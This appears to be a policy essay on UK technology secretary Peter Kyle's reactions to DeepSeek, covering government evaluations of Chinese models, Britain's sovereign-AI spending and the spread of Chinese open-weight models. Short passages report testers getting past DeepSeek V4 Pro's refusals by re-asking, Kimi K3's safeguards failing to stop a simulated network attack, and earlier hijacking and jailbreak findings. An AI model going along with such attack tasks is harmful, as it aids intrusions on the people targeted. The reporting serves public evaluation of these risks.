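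Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the report in openly political terms, calling it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and saying it showed that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to look closely at which models and tests CAISI chose, but a weaker reason to doubt the measurements, because any competent laboratory can download the same DeepSeek models and repeat many of the tests.

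### Later tests, including AISI's own

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek again in spring 2026, when the company released V4 Pro. It used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model gets an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. CAISI scaled the scores so that every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 would have a roughly 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

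CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on well-known mathematics and science problems, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a programming test CAISI had kept private. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the 2025 finding on cost. The evaluation covered only ability and cost, so it did not update the alarming earlier results on hijacking and jailbreaks.

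AISI had become less secretive. In December 2025 it published its Frontier AI Trends Report, which *AI Security Institute* (2025), a government factsheet, calls its "first public overview" of two years of testing. In July 2026 it published results for a named DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI gave the model 70 hacking tasks of varying difficulty, with five attempts at each. It did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before V4 Pro.

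V4 Pro did worse in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got less far than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier on cyber. But a full-length run cost an estimated $1.19, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5. V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times.

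AISI also said it had privately tested open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and that they were six to ten months behind closed frontier models on cyber. It did not list the models, but R1 may have been among them, since DeepSeek released it in January 2025. If so, AISI did carry out Kyle's instruction on the model that had prompted the questions. AISI also drew the distinction that Chapman had missed, noting that people can host open-weight models privately "with no data returning to the model providers".

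The same month, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model by another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. They published their findings on 23 July, a week after the model's release and before its weights were due to come out, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. In Munich, Kyle had offered such results only to allies, but Britain and the United States made these public, including the finding about the safeguards, without giving instructions for the attack.

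All of AISI's published work on V4 Pro and K3 concerns cyber-attacks. AISI warned readers not to draw conclusions about other abilities from its V4 Pro results. It has not examined what the DeepSeek app does with personal data, which was never part of its job. On 12 October 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists and had kept its access to the most powerful models before their release, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He did not mention DeepSeek.

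Viscount Camrose, a Conservative peer, brought DeepSeek up again the next month, asking whether American officials had raised security concerns about it with Britain before Washington published its order removing it from civilian agencies. Lord Wood of Anfield replied for the Foreign Office on 25 November that the government does not comment on confidential discussions with international partners. He said it "continues to monitor potential national security risks" from AI technologies and would act where necessary. Almost 22 months earlier, officials had told the Guardian much the same about DeepSeek, which Wood's answer did not name.

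## What Kyle said about competition with China

Kyle said more about DeepSeek as a competitor than as a security risk, and sounded happier doing so. In January 2025 he treated its success as a sign that Britain could do the same. By mid-February he was also arguing that democracies had to keep their lead in AI, which is somewhat at odds with his earlier delight at DeepSeek's success.

### From "fantastic" to democratic leadership

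In the News Agents interview of 28 January, Kyle said that Britain had everything that made Silicon Valley "so magical", but that nobody had brought it together. He said the government was going to change that. According to Walters and colleagues, he praised the skill of DeepSeek's developers and called what they were producing "fantastic, because we have those parts". He added that Britain should be doing it too, "and we will".

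Kyle did not say exactly what "it" was. Britain could have copied DeepSeek by training a frontier model, by publishing one for anyone to use, or by getting more out of its researchers with less money. Since he was talking about Britain's answer to Silicon Valley, a strong model from a British company seems the fairest test of his prediction.

Donald Trump was also fairly cheerful. He wanted American industry to treat DeepSeek as a "wake-up call" and be "laser-focused on competing to win", but he thought cheaper AI could be a good thing, because companies would spend less for the same result. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, was confident that "we'll restore American dominance", according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI*. Kyle arguably had the better reason to be pleased, because Britain had no lead comparable to America's to defend.

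Kyle's emphasis shifted before the AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. He told the Guardian that he was "enthused and motivated" by DeepSeek and "not fearful", but that "western, liberal, democratic" countries should stay at the forefront of AI. *West must take lead in AI race, warns UK technology secretary* (Milmo, 2025) called this a "veiled warning to China". Kyle said he was not singling out one country, but China seems to be the only one he could have meant.

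Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration on open, safe and trustworthy AI. The chair of the Commons science committee asked Kyle about this on 12 February. According to the reply in Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2025), the government had wanted to raise national security at the summit, and the issue had "prevented us from signing the overall agreement". Britain had signed other documents in Paris, including a statement on cyber security with France. Neither the question nor the reply mentioned DeepSeek or China, and there is no good reason to treat the refusal as a response to either.

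Another MP asked why Britain had not joined the EU countries that signed. That was an awkward background for Kyle's speech in Munich two days later. He mentioned DeepSeek only in passing and said success depended on "the democratic world rallying together to maintain our leadership in AI".

In January Kyle had talked about what Britain could build, but by Munich his argument was about the democracies as a group, in which the United States was far ahead. On Kyle's terms, the democracies would succeed if American companies kept their lead, even if Britain built nothing and bought all its AI from them.

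### Whether a cheaper model helps Britain

The Spectator's *How DeepSeek can help Britain* (2025), published on the day of Kyle's interview, argued optimistically that Britain could now develop its own AI and rely less on American suppliers. It said that domestic development had cost too much for any country except the United States and China until DeepSeek used older chips and a more efficient method. A British company could also build on R1, whose weights were already public.

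Even The Spectator thought a cheap method would not be enough. It wanted state support, more computing power and, above all, better access to data, perhaps through a national collection of public-sector records for training British models. It acknowledged that people might be uneasy about using NHS data this way.

A more serious problem is that everyone could use the methods that saved DeepSeek money. An American company with far more chips could adopt them and spend the savings on a larger model. Britain could then build the previous year's best model more cheaply, but it would be no closer to building the current best one.

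The government's later spending also suggests that the price of a training run was not the main obstacle. According to *UK wants to build sovereign AI* (2026), a new public fund of up to £500 million could invest up to £20 million in a single start-up, or give it up to a million hours on AI chips. At DeepSeek's assumed prices, £20 million (about $27 million) would have rented the computing for V3 and R1 more than four times over. An experienced team and the many experiments that come before a successful run are probably harder to obtain.

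OpenAI had just raised $122 billion, about 180 times the size of the fund. So Kyle was right that cheaper training helps a mid-sized country, but it helps more with building a useful model than with catching up to the leaders.

### Whether Britain still needed the data centres

On 10 February, as the Paris summit opened, the government invited councils and companies to propose sites for its AI growth zones, where new data centres would be built. Two weeks earlier, investors had sold Nvidia's shares because they feared that AI would need fewer chips than expected. If they were right, Britain might not need much of the capacity it was about to build.

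There are good answers to this. A company trains a model once but needs computing power every time somebody uses it, and reasoning models such as R1 generate a lot of text before they answer. Lower prices may also encourage so much extra use that total demand for computing power rises. A data centre isn't tied to one company's model, so a British one could run R1.

Ministers also wanted AI infrastructure in Britain for reasons of control. In the same Commons session, the government said it wanted that infrastructure "with data stored here and processed here". This motive would remain even if models were cheaper to train and needed fewer chips.

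Demand for public computing has since been strong. The Sovereign AI Fund reported in *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) that it had received over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million hours on AI chips. That is roughly 23 times what DeepSeek reported using for V3 and R1, ignoring differences between chips. Some applicants might not have paid the market price for this subsidised computing, but the figures still suggest that DeepSeek had not made the extra capacity pointless.

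The government also kept spending on AI. *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (Blackman, 2026) described a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, a £750 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, and nearly £4 billion in private commitments from the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company Nebius.

Building the data centres was harder. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that by July 2026 some projects faced fifteen-year waits for grid connections. Industrial electricity cost three times as much in Britain as in America, 80% of working data-centre capacity was still in London, and thousands of jobs promised to the north-east had not arrived. The grid has evidently hindered Kyle's plan more than anything DeepSeek discovered about training.

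### Admiring the engineers while distrusting the state

Kyle could admire DeepSeek's engineering and still object to the Chinese government's influence over it, because a more efficient way of training a model works as well in Britain as in China. The Spectator took both positions in one article. It held up DeepSeek as an example to follow but warned that mass adoption would spread Beijing's view of the world.

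But it is harder to be "enthused" by a Chinese advance while insisting that democracies stay ahead. In Munich, Kyle said that only countries with a deep understanding of AI could deliver for their citizens in this century. If that is true, a better Chinese model narrows the lead he wanted to protect. He could reasonably have replied that the shock would push democracies to work harder, which is roughly what Trump meant by a wake-up call. But Kyle never said what Britain should do if the shock didn't have that effect.

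The reset with Beijing that Claims Journal described may help to explain why he was so reluctant to name China. A later dispute showed that openly criticising China could strain relations. In November 2026 the foreign ministry in Beijing reacted angrily to reports that the National Cyber Security Centre had warned that China was "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. Its spokesperson said Britain was damaging mutual trust, according to *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

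Relying on a democratic ally also proved risky. In June 2026 an American export order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own overseas staff, from using some of the company's models. Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone rather than block only some users. British firms that had started building on them lost access overnight, and the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* called this "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". The episode supported Kyle's January position better than his February one, because British companies lost access even though the United States had kept its lead.

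### Britain's record since

Nearly two years later, Kyle's "we will" promise remains mostly unfulfilled. Britain had some of what he mentioned. Demis Hassabis, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, founded DeepMind in London, but Google owns it, so its models hardly count as British in the sense Kyle seemed to intend.

The most direct attempt to build one is Lumen Sovereign, a planned model from the London start-up Cosine. BT, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and BAE Systems joined the project in June 2026, almost seventeen months after Kyle's interview. City AM's *Britain’s first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing* described it as the country's first sovereign frontier model. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cosine intended to train it on Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer. The model was still in development on 22 July, when Mobile News'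 *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems* reported that Vodafone had also joined.

Flower Labs, a University of Cambridge spinout, got further. In September 2026 it launched a model that it presented as a rival to those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tech.eu's *Cambridge University spinout launches AI model "competitive" with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). If independent tests confirm that it is competitive, the model may be the closest anyone has come to fulfilling Kyle's prediction. But a company's description of its own product is weak evidence, and no British open-weight language model is known to have had an effect comparable to R1's.

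Some public research money has gone into avoiding a direct race. UKRI, the government's main research funder, launched two laboratories to look for new kinds of AI. One laboratory is meant to produce open-source models. Jakob Foerster, the Oxford academic who leads the other, said that Britain could not win "simply by trying to outspend the largest technology companies". He hopes to find more efficient methods. Kyle admired similar efficiency in DeepSeek, though the research may take years to produce results.

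In June 2026, CNBC asked Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, whether £1 billion was really enough to compete with China and the United States. She said it absolutely was, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *英国科技大臣：在AI领域，绝对能跟中美争一争* (2026), and argued that modest public investment could matter a lot to start-ups and attract private money. By 30 November she was less satisfied. She wrote in *Prepare or decline* (2026) that Britain would succeed only if AI became a top priority for government, and added, "This has not been the case so far." She was urging the new prime minister to change course, but her complaint also covers the period when she and Kyle were in charge.

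Britain has done better at testing AI models than at making them. Cavanaugh and Singer report that the AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. They think this expertise, along with British strengths in scientific AI and chip design, could give the country bargaining power. That is a respectable position for a mid-sized country, but not the one Kyle said Britain would take.

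### The spread of Chinese open-weight models

Chinese companies have made open weights a large part of their business. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, found that the United States had no open-weight alternative that matched Chinese models on price and performance. If American companies had not managed that with all their money, it is less surprising that Britain has not either.

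In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, an article for the security news site The Record, Smalley (2026) reports that start-ups and Fortune 500 companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The committees looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Between them, the three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

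IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models helped Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The company ran customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely the models are used.

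The committees' account of how the models became so cheap is a problem for Kyle's argument. They found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. Leading developers were also making heavy losses, the committees found, which state investment funds and subsidised computing helped them to bear. Two Republicans who want a national effort to build American rivals led the inquiry, and its findings concern the Chinese industry as a whole, not R1 specifically. But if the findings are even partly right, Britain would have needed years of subsidy, and perhaps a willingness to copy, as well as better coordination to do the same.

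The gap between the two countries' models has also narrowed in some areas. The committees cite an American developer's finding that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber-attack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The American lead may be longer outside this one dangerous skill, but five months is a small margin for the leadership Kyle wanted democracies to maintain.

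Britain has to decide whether to treat Chinese AI models as a threat or as a cheaper alternative to American ones. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues against following any American ban, because it would most hurt British firms that can't afford the leading American models. It cites the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's estimate that 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. DeepSeek and its successors have probably done more to make AI affordable for these British firms than any British model has.

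Open access to Chinese models may not last. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company can keep running weights it has already downloaded, but it can't count on getting the next version. A British start-up may therefore want a home-grown alternative for much the same reason as one that lost access to Anthropic's models.

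### Kyle's later remarks on China

No later statement by Kyle about DeepSeek or Chinese AI has been found. As business secretary, he spoke about China mostly in terms of trade. On a visit to Beijing in September 2025, he called China's economic might "unignorable" (Cash, 2025, *China cannot be ignored, Britain's trade minister says*). He still brought up security. According to the UK government's *Secretary of State for Business and Trade visit to China factsheet* (2025), he raised Chinese companies' military support for Russia and limits on rare earth exports, and complained about unfair competition.

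Kyle was warmer by 1 July 2026, when he welcomed a Chinese trade delegation. In his *Trade Secretary speech at UK-China JETCO* (2026), he said Britain's industrial strategy and China's five-year plan were "very well aligned", and that their overlapping sectors created opportunities for both countries. His examples included shipping technology, snooker and life sciences, but he did not mention AI.
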